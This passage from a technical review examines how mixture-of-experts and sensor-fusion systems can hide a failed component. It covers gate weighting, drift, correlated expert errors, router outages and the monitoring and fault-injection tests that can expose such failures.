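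But a sensor's usual weight can also change for good reasons. The sleep model in *NAPS* (Dei Rossi, van der Meer and colleagues, 2025) uses signals from the brain (EEG), eyes (EOG) and muscles (EMG) to assign each 30-second stretch of a recording to one of five sleep stages. The EEG channels got 64% of the total weight in deep sleep, but in REM sleep, when the eyes move rapidly, they got 45% and the EOG channels got 49%. An alarm set to go off when the EEG weight drops by a quarter could therefore go off whenever the sleeper moved from deep sleep to REM sleep.

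The sleep model's total weight for each type of signal also depends on the number of channels. During waking periods, the average EEG channel and the average EOG channel both had a weight of 0.035. The EEG's total was 0.56 and the EOG's was 0.36 because there were more EEG channels.

Dei Rossi and colleagues simulated a failure by replacing the predictions from some channels with uninformative ones for 100 stretches, or 50 minutes. When four EEG channels failed, their weight moved mainly to the remaining EEG channels. When all the EOG channels failed, their weight moved to the EEG and EMG. The published results are heat maps, so the size of the shifts is hard to judge. Uninformative predictions are also probably the easiest kind of failure for a gate to detect, whereas a loose electrode could produce a signal that the expert confidently misclassifies.

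### What separates the cases

| System | What trains the weights | Corrupted inputs in training? | Weight on a corrupted input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gate in Shim and colleagues | Final task | Yes | Often high |
| Gate with target weights in Shim and colleagues | Final task and each signal's own loss | Yes | Low |
| Clinical model in Palo and colleagues | Mainly the final task | No, only missing inputs | Falls for laboratory data, erratic for ECG, flat for X-ray |
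| Driving model in Tao and colleagues | Driving task, using variances trained on recorded damage | Yes | Falls when one sensor is damaged |
| Sleep model in Dei Rossi and colleagues | Final task | No, only missing inputs | Falls when predictions become uninformative |

Training a gate on corrupted examples isn't enough to make its weights show which component is reliable, since the ordinary gate from 2019 was trained that way and its weights didn't. Such training isn't always necessary either, because the laboratory weight and the sleep model's weights fell without it.

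An explicit variance estimate isn't enough by itself to show which component is reliable. When Palo and colleagues severely corrupted the ECG, its average estimated variance fell from 5.3 to 3.3, although it should have risen. Its reliability weight also moved in the wrong direction, so the ECG's average precision in the fusion nearly doubled, from 0.12 to 0.23.

The two systems whose weights responded most dependably to random damage had a training signal about the condition of each component, which was the component's own loss in one system and the recorded damage in the other. The training signal is the most plausible explanation for their dependability, but the evidence is thin. Only the 2019 study compared gates with and without such a training signal on the same task, and it showed the weights of just one of nine signals. The other studies differ in their tasks, architectures and faults.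 A training signal based on recorded damage also covers only the kinds of damage that engineers thought to simulate, which may be why real faults are a harder test.

### Weighting experts by their own confidence

Some systems weight each expert by its confidence instead of training a separate gate. This adds little computation and needs no reliability labels, but it works only if an expert's confidence drops when its input gets worse.

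Training can even push confidence in the wrong direction. Yaghoubi and Haselbeck (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Crossmodal Fusion for Classification of Animal Behavior*, classify pig calls and dog barks with two experts, one for the raw sound wave and one for its spectrogram, a picture of the sound's frequencies over time. For each hidden feature, the wave expert's weight is

w_wave = σ_spec / (σ_wave + σ_spec)

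so the expert with the smaller uncertainty σ gets more weight. To train σ without labels, they add a loss term that makes the ranking of confidence match the ranking of difficulty, measured by each expert's classification loss. This term pushes the harder cases towards higher confidence. Part of it also compares the two experts with each other, which pushes the one with the larger error towards a larger weight.

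The system still reached 59.4% accuracy on pig calls, compared with 56.4% for joining the two sets of features and 57.7% for the spectrogram alone. The term has a small coefficient, and the other losses also shape σ, so the final uncertainties may not follow it. But the higher accuracy doesn't show that a small σ marks the more reliable expert.

In *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026) tested confidence weighting on three systems with two channels each. One predicts engagement with Reddit posts from their text and from data about the author and community. Another labels messages from a Kyiv news channel as distress or support, using text and readers' behaviour. The third judges sentiment, with speech as one channel and sound and video as the other. When one channel degraded, weighting by confidence matched plain averaging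 to three decimal places. On Reddit, both methods had an error rate of 0.45 when the text channel failed and 0.33 when the other channel failed.

Their explanation is that a degraded channel makes confident mistakes instead of becoming less confident. The match also has a simpler explanation. Let p₁ and p₂ be the two channels' probabilities for one of two classes, and let dᵢ = pᵢ − ½. Plain averaging picks the class by the sign of d₁ + d₂, so when the channels disagree it follows the one whose probability is further from ½. Multiplying each dᵢ by a weight that rises with |dᵢ| makes the larger one count even more, so the sign of the sum doesn't change.

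If the camera gives a car probability of 0.9 and the LiDAR gives 0.05, plain averaging gives 0.475. Weighting each expert by its confidence in its preferred answer, 0.9 and 0.95, gives 0.46. Both methods predict no car. With two channels and two classes, as in the Reddit and Kyiv systems, this form of confidence weighting never changes the decision from that of plain averaging, whether or not a channel has failed. It can matter with three or more experts, or when the vehicle brakes at a threshold other than one half.

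The match is therefore weak evidence of whether failed channels stay confident, and the comparison with the best single channel is more informative. When the speech channel failed in the sentiment system, the error rate was 0.431 for the intact sound-and-video channel alone and 0.511 for both kinds of fusion. If the failed channel had become unsure, the average would mostly have followed the intact one. The failed channel evidently stayed confident enough to override the intact one and worsen the result.

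Confidence is also hard to compare between experts, which is why Park and colleagues' detector did so badly when it had no router and kept the most confident prediction.

### Measuring distance from tested conditions

Shakhovska and colleagues instead propose weighting each channel mainly by its drift, meaning how much its data have changed since engineers tested it. To measure drift, they train a classifier to tell recent inputs from those in a reference period, which requires no labels for the task itself. Drift is 0 if the classifier can only guess and 1 if it separates the two perfectly. A channel loses weight when its drift exceeds the level at which it passed its tests. The method also uses a confidence measure calibrated on held-out data.

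Drift tends to accompany lower reliability. In a separate test on war-related Telegram messages, drift rose from 0.20 in January to 0.75 in May. Over the same months, the share of the model's prediction sets that contained the right answer fell from 93% to 82%, against a target of 90%.

The drift-based weights gave lower error rates when a channel failed:

| System and failed channel | Plain average and confidence weights | Drift-based weights |
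|---|---|---|
| Reddit, text | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| Reddit, author and community data | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| Kyiv news | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| Sentiment, speech | 0.511 | 0.431 |

They did not reduce performance on clean data. In the sentiment system, they did exactly as well as the intact channel alone, which was still wrong 43% of the time.

Drift is a property of a collection of data, so it can't show that a particular frame is bad. The Telegram and Reddit experiments measured it over months and years. A car could compare data from the last few seconds of driving with data from its test drives, but just after a sensor failed, most of the recent data would still be good.

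Drift also measures how much an input has changed, which may not match how much the change hurts predictions. The blurred X-rays in the clinical study differed from the training images but barely affected the AUROC. A drift-based gate could have reduced their weight, although the X-ray was the most informative of the three inputs. Conversely, a slightly misaligned LiDAR could show almost no drift while putting every object in the wrong place.

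In the Kyiv system, when the text channel failed, the behavioural data were too poor and had changed too much to replace it, and none of the three methods made up for the loss. Shakhovska and colleagues recommend that the system abstain in such cases. A softmax gate's weights must sum to one, so they can't show that the system should abstain, and the gate needs a separate warning signal. The driving model of Tao and colleagues has such a signal, an overall uncertainty for its planned path, which they designed to rise when damage is severe or affects both sensors.

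## How can a good combined prediction hide a failed component, and what exposes it?

A gated system can lose an expert and still score well, because each expert affects the combined score only in proportion to the inputs it handles. Suppose a hard gate sends 95% of inputs to expert A, which is right on 96% of them, and the other 5% to expert B, which is right on 80%. The combined accuracy is

0.95 × 0.96 + 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.952

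If B breaks and its accuracy falls to 50%, the combined accuracy becomes 0.95 × 0.96 + 0.05 × 0.50 = 0.937. The combined accuracy falls by B's share of inputs times B's loss of accuracy, so a 30-point drop in B lowers it by only 1.5 points. If B handled only 1% of inputs, the same drop would lower it by 0.3 points.

An engineer who checks 1,000 labelled inputs could easily attribute the 1.5-point drop to chance, since the standard error of the measured accuracy is about 0.7 points. But about 50 of those inputs went to B, and accuracy on those fell by more than five standard errors. It would take nearly 6,000 labelled inputs for the combined score to show the failure as clearly. If B is the fog expert, its 5% may also be the inputs where a mistake does the most harm.

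### When the gate routes around the failure

In that example the gate kept using B. A better gate might detect the failure and send B's inputs to A. If A is right on 70% of them, the combined accuracy is 0.947, only half a percentage point below its value before B failed, even though the system now depends on a single expert.

Large language models tolerate losses of this kind well. *ReviveMoE* (2026) made some of the experts in DeepSeek V3, an open language model, unavailable to its router. Losing up to 1/32 of the experts had minimal effect on accuracy, so a deployment that spreads them over 32 or more processors can lose one processor with little loss of accuracy. *Mixture of Thoughts* (2025) combines seven whole language models and runs three per query. Removing any one of the seven at test time, with the router unchanged, reduced accuracy by 0.57 points on average.

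A small drop, though, may mean either that the remaining experts cover for the missing one or that the missing one never contributed anything.

### Experts that were never fit to take over

A starved expert can go unnoticed as long as a strong one keeps working. This happened in the detectors that scored zero without LiDAR even though their cameras were intact. *AIM* (2025) found a milder case in a model that uses sound and video. After joint training, the audio branch did about as well as when trained alone, but the visual branch did substantially worse, so checking only the audio branch would not have revealed the problem.

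Balancing the load across experts doesn't rule out hidden failures. In *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training*, Teng, Li and Wen (2026) trained language models with a load-balancing loss, then made each token use the experts that the router ranked in the middle instead of at the top. The prediction loss rose from 3.187 to 7.249. This rise probably overstates how bad the experts themselves are, because later layers had never received features from those combinations of experts. Still, a plausible routing mistake in such a model makes its predictions much worse.

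Their remedy gives more weight in training to the tokens on which an expert's loss is high. It cut the extra loss under forced misrouting by only 4.3%, to a total of 7.071. Average scores on ordinary benchmarks rose slightly, from 66.3% to 67.7% in the larger model, but the middle-ranked experts were still far from usable substitutes.

### Experts that fail together

A gate can only help if at least one expert is right. Suppose three experts are each wrong on 1% of inputs. If their errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong on about 0.03% of inputs. If all three are wrong together on half of the inputs each gets wrong, the vote is wrong on at least 0.5%, about 17 times as often. For a yes-or-no question, no gate can correct these shared errors, because any weighted average of probabilities on the wrong side of one half is also on the wrong side.

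Software engineers met this problem before gated networks existed. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately and a voter takes the majority answer, in the hope that the teams will make different mistakes. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for an anti-missile system, which decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 test cases and then ran on a million random ones.

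Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, when about 126 would be expected from their separate failure rates if failures were independent. On two tests, eight programs failed.

The programs failed together because some parts of the problem were hard for everyone. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives the same answer in exact arithmetic but not at limited precision. About half of the faults involved two or more programs, and in a preliminary analysis every shared fault appeared at both universities. Knight and Leveson studied only one application, and they concluded that reliability may be lower than the independence assumption predicts, not that the method is useless.

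*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. Five agent systems produced 48 working programs in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of the million tests, compared with 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many programs made the same geometric mistake, computing the circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle containing them. Programs from different agents or in different languages often failed on the same inputs.

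Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, and 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of the single programs. More than half of the single-program average came from one program with 10,469 failures, so much of the gain came from outvoting it. Voting couldn't correct mistakes that the programs shared, and the worst groups failed 419 times.

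Sensor experts have different physical weaknesses, so their errors should be less alike than those of programs written to the same specification. But experts trained on the same recordings learn from the same labelling errors and lack examples of the same rare situations, and heavy snow blinds the camera and the LiDAR at once.

### When the gate is the part that fails

Every prediction passes through the gate, so the gate is a single point of failure. Suppose two experts each give a usable prediction on 99% of inputs, and their failures are independent. Both then fail on only 0.01% of inputs. If, on just 0.1% of inputs, the gate picks an unusable expert when the other is usable, it causes ten times as many failures as the experts do. The weather detector's score in fog dropped from 95.3 to 11.4 when it got a worse gate, even though its experts stayed the same.

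OpenAI had a public failure of this kind in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5 with an "autoswitcher" that chose which model answered each query. According to Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025), chief executive Sam Altman said the switcher had been down for part of a day and that GPT-5 "seemed way dumber" as a result. Users noticed the worse answers but couldn't easily tell that the switcher had failed and not the models. In his post, which the software developer Willison (2025) reproduced, Altman also promised to make it clearer which model was answering a query.

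InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes three overlapping bugs, one of them a routing error, that intermittently made Anthropic's Claude models worse that summer. The company's own evaluations missed the problem. Its explanation, quoted in Willison's *Anthropic*, was partly that Claude "often recovers well from isolated mistakes". A capable model can hide a fault in the system around it, much as a strong expert can hide a weak one in a combined prediction.

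The harm from a routing error depends on how specialised the experts are. *Robustness of Mixtures of Experts to Feature Noise* (2026) compares specialised experts with a single general estimator. Under some conditions, the specialists handle noisy inputs better when the router chooses correctly. But if the noise looks like another expert's inputs, the router can pick that expert with high probability, and the general estimator may then do better than the wrong specialist.

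The experts can be more vulnerable than the gate. *Optimizing Robustness and Accuracy in Mixture of Experts* (2025) attacked the gate and the experts of image classifiers separately, using small image changes designed to cause mistakes. The experts were significantly more vulnerable, which the paper attributes to their greater complexity. *Robust Mixture-of-Expert Training for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) trained gates to resist such attacks and then trained the experts the same way. The whole system improved, but the gates lost some of their resistance. A gate that passed its tests therefore needs testing again after any change to the experts.

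### A deployed ensemble under component failure

The most direct study of this problem is *Fusion Under Component Failure* (September 2026), in which Singh, Verma and colleagues examined a system they had built and deployed to recognise AI-generated images. The system combines five scores from three open detectors, one of which, AIDE, comes in three separately trained versions. The combiner is a stack of small decision trees rather than a softmax gate, but it also learns from data how much to rely on each component. If a detector can't score an image, the system marks its score as missing, and each tree sends a missing value down a default branch.

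On 2,000 images of faces, half of them made by the image generator StyleGAN, the combined system had an accuracy of 94.7%. The best single detector, a version of AIDE trained on a similar generator, had the same accuracy and a higher AUROC (0.996 against 0.990). The equal accuracies hid a large difference in false alarms, as the combined system wrongly flagged 6.6% of the real images and the single detector 0.7%. If 1% of the images in a stream were synthetic, 13% of the combined system's alarms would be correct, compared with 57% of the single detector's.

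The average also hid a component that contributed almost nothing. When Singh and colleagues removed the weakest detector and refitted the combiner, the AUROC changed by 0.0003. That detector labelled every image in their second collection as real, including the 30 fakes.

An ensemble should also be compared with its best member plus a calibrator, a simple correction that turns the detector's raw score into a usable probability. In an early draft, Singh and colleagues reported that the ensemble lost this comparison outright. They later found that they had fitted the calibrator on the face images but the combiner on a different collection. When they refitted the combiner on the faces too, the ensemble reached 98.1% accuracy, against 96.6% for the calibrated detector. The ensemble had therefore lost only as deployed, with a combiner fitted on other data, and they corrected the claim in the published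 version.

The second collection was 80 screenshots, 50 real and 30 AI-generated. The deployed system's accuracy fell to 50%, below the 62.5% that comes from always answering "real", and its AUROC was 0.41. The detector that had done best on the faces fell from an AUROC of 0.996 to 0.46. With so few images, every detector's confidence interval included 0.5, so none could be distinguished from chance. The cause is uncertain. All the real faces shared one set of JPEG compression settings and all the synthetic ones another, so the detectors may have learned to recognize the compression, which screenshots erase.

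No detector failed to score any of these 2,080 images, so neither collection tested what happens when a component drops out. Singh and colleagues therefore built 14 inputs, one ordinary image and 13 awkward ones, such as unusual colour formats, a truncated file and a text file with an image extension. Eight of the awkward ones caused no trouble. Three were unreadable, every detector failed, and the system correctly refused to answer. The other two produced these results, where 1 means certainly AI-generated:

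| Input | Scores missing | Surviving scores | Combined probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image of 1 × 1 pixel | 4 of 5 | 0.02 | 0.9985 |
| Image of 4096 × 3 pixels | 3 of 5 | 0.28 and 0.22 | 0.9991 |

Every working detector rated the image as probably real, but the combined system rated it as almost certainly fake. The combiner's training data contained no missing scores, so its default branches for missing scores were not learned from data. When all five scores are missing, it outputs 0.9995.

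The three AIDE versions dropped out together in both cases because they share one preprocessing step. Tests that delete scores at random miss this kind of joint failure. When Singh and colleagues deleted a quarter of the scores at random, accuracy fell from 98.1% to 86.3%, which is a serious drop but much less severe than a reversed verdict.

The same fault had already occurred in practice. A software error on Apple chips made AIDE return invalid numbers for every image, and the system presented a verdict from two detectors as the agreement of all five. One document got a probability of 1.00 on one run and 0.02 on another. Earlier, detectors had returned 0.0 when they couldn't read a file, which the combiner treated as a confident "real" prediction. In nine of the eleven listed defects, a failure looks like a normal value.

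A softmax gate has the same weakness. Suppose the camera expert gives a probability of 0.9 with a weight of 0.6, and the LiDAR expert crashes and returns 0 with a weight of 0.4. The combined probability is 0.54, so a car that brakes only at 0.6 or above doesn't brake. If the software instead removes the LiDAR expert and rescales the remaining weight to 1, the probability is 0.9.

Singh and colleagues recommend putting such rules outside the learned part. Their preferred rule refuses to answer unless at least two different detector designs have reported, and it counts three versions of AIDE as one design. This rule would have blocked the answer for the single pixel. For the thin strip, averaging the surviving scores gives 0.25, in line with both working detectors. They also considered training the combiner on missing scores, but that covers only the failures engineers have already thought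 of, and the combiner's output would still be arbitrary for any other failure. People can inspect how a fixed rule behaves in advance.

The study shows that these reversals can happen but doesn't measure how often they do. It covers one system, and its rules were chosen after the two failures they fix had been observed.

### Tolerating a failure and not knowing about it

Redundancy is meant to let a system survive the loss of a part, so a combined score that barely moves when one fails is the intended result. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis et al., 2004) calls the continuous correction of faults by redundant parts "masking" and lists it among the ordinary means of fault tolerance. It adds that masking conceals a gradual and possibly fatal loss of redundancy, so practical systems generally combine it with error detection.

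Redundancy protects a system much better when failures are detected and repaired. Suppose a system needs at least one of two experts, and each breaks on any given day with probability 0.001, independently. If engineers find and repair a broken expert every night, the system fails only when both break on the same day, and the chance of that over a year is about 0.04%. If nobody notices the first failure, the chance that both have broken by the end of the year is about 9%.

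Some safety systems use redundancy mainly to detect faults. Knight and Leveson describe the flap controls of the Airbus A310, where two separate programs ran in parallel. If their outputs differed by more than a threshold, the system disconnected itself and the pilots had to use backup procedures. In a Swedish railway system with two programs, any difference between them turned the signals red. A car at speed can't always stop, so it needs to keep predicting while it reports the fault.

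### Tests before deployment

The most basic test is to score every expert alone, both on all inputs and on the inputs that the gate sends to it. In the example at the start, these measurements would change as follows when B breaks and the gate doesn't react:

| Measurement | B working | B broken |
|---|---|---|
| Combined accuracy | 95.2% | 93.7% |
| A's accuracy on its inputs | 96% | 96% |
| B's accuracy on its inputs | 80% | 50% |
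| B's load | 5% | 5% |
| Routing entropy, if the top weight is always 0.99 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

The same records show whether experts fail together. Two experts that are each wrong on 10% of inputs would both be wrong on 1% if their errors were independent. If both are wrong on 6%, a gate that picks one of them can be right at most 94% of the time. However, separate scores don't reveal the gate's mistakes or failures in conditions missing from the test data.

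Experts that output internal features rather than predictions have no accuracy of their own, but engineers can train a linear probe, a simple classifier, on the frozen features to find out what information they contain. *Strong Fused Performance Can Mask Branch Collapse in a Dual-View Heart-Sound Classifier* (2026) applies three checks to a two-branch model: removing one branch's input to measure how much the model relies on it, probing each branch, and probing an untrained copy with the same starting weights. The untrained copy serves as a baseline because even a random network passes on some usable information, so a decent probe score alone doesn't prove that a branch has learned anything.

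Forcing the gate to select each expert in turn tests whether the rest of the system can work with that expert, and comparing the forced results with the gate's own choice on each input shows where the gate errs. This test revealed that the camera-LiDAR detector with one gate value per frame contained an expert that scored zero without LiDAR. When later layers follow the gate, a poor result is ambiguous because those layers may be unused to the input they get when the gate is forced. Testing only on healthy data also doesn't show how well an expert performs once a sensor has degraded, even if the result is good.

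Fault injection fills part of that gap. An injected fault should have the same effects as its real cause, so a broken preprocessing step should disable every expert that uses it, as it did for AIDE. Keeping some kinds of fault out of training also helps, because the test then includes unfamiliar ones. Injection misses faults the engineers didn't think of, and it doesn't show how often any fault happens on the road.

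### Monitoring a running system

Comparing routing entropy with load takes little extra compute and no labels, because the gate already computes its weights. It catches failures that barely change the combined accuracy. If the gate stops using expert B, combined accuracy falls by only half a point, but B's load drops from 5% to nearly zero. Low entropy on single inputs, together with a load that has shifted to one expert, is a reason to look closer, though a change in the weather can produce the same pattern. If B breaks and the gate keeps using it, neither entropy nor load changes, so this check misses the failure.

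Expert health therefore needs a log that the gate doesn't write. *Surviving Partial Rank Failures in Wide Expert-Parallel MoE Inference* (2026) describes a system for running large language models that keeps a table of which processors hold a copy of each expert. If the processors holding an expert fail, the system records the expert as missing and restores it from a backup in ordinary memory, without having to infer the loss from the router's behaviour or from worse answers.

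A system with a few sensor experts could log whether each one received fresh input, answered in time and returned finite numbers, along with its gate weight and the rule that handled any failure. Singh and colleagues now run a fixed dummy image through AIDE whenever it loads, and move AIDE to another processor if the result is invalid. Engineers could extend this by regularly running a few inputs with known answers through every expert, so that even those the gate seldom or never picks have current scores.

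Such checks catch an expert that has stopped working more easily than one that gives wrong answers. A slightly misaligned LiDAR still delivers fresh data, and its expert still returns plausible numbers on time. Known-answer inputs don't help there because they were recorded while the alignment was good. Running all the experts on a small sample of live inputs and logging how often they disagree would catch some of these faults without labels. It can't catch a fault that the experts share, because they then agree on the wrong answer. Finding shared faults takes labelled samples from recent driving, including enough from each expert's share of the inputs.
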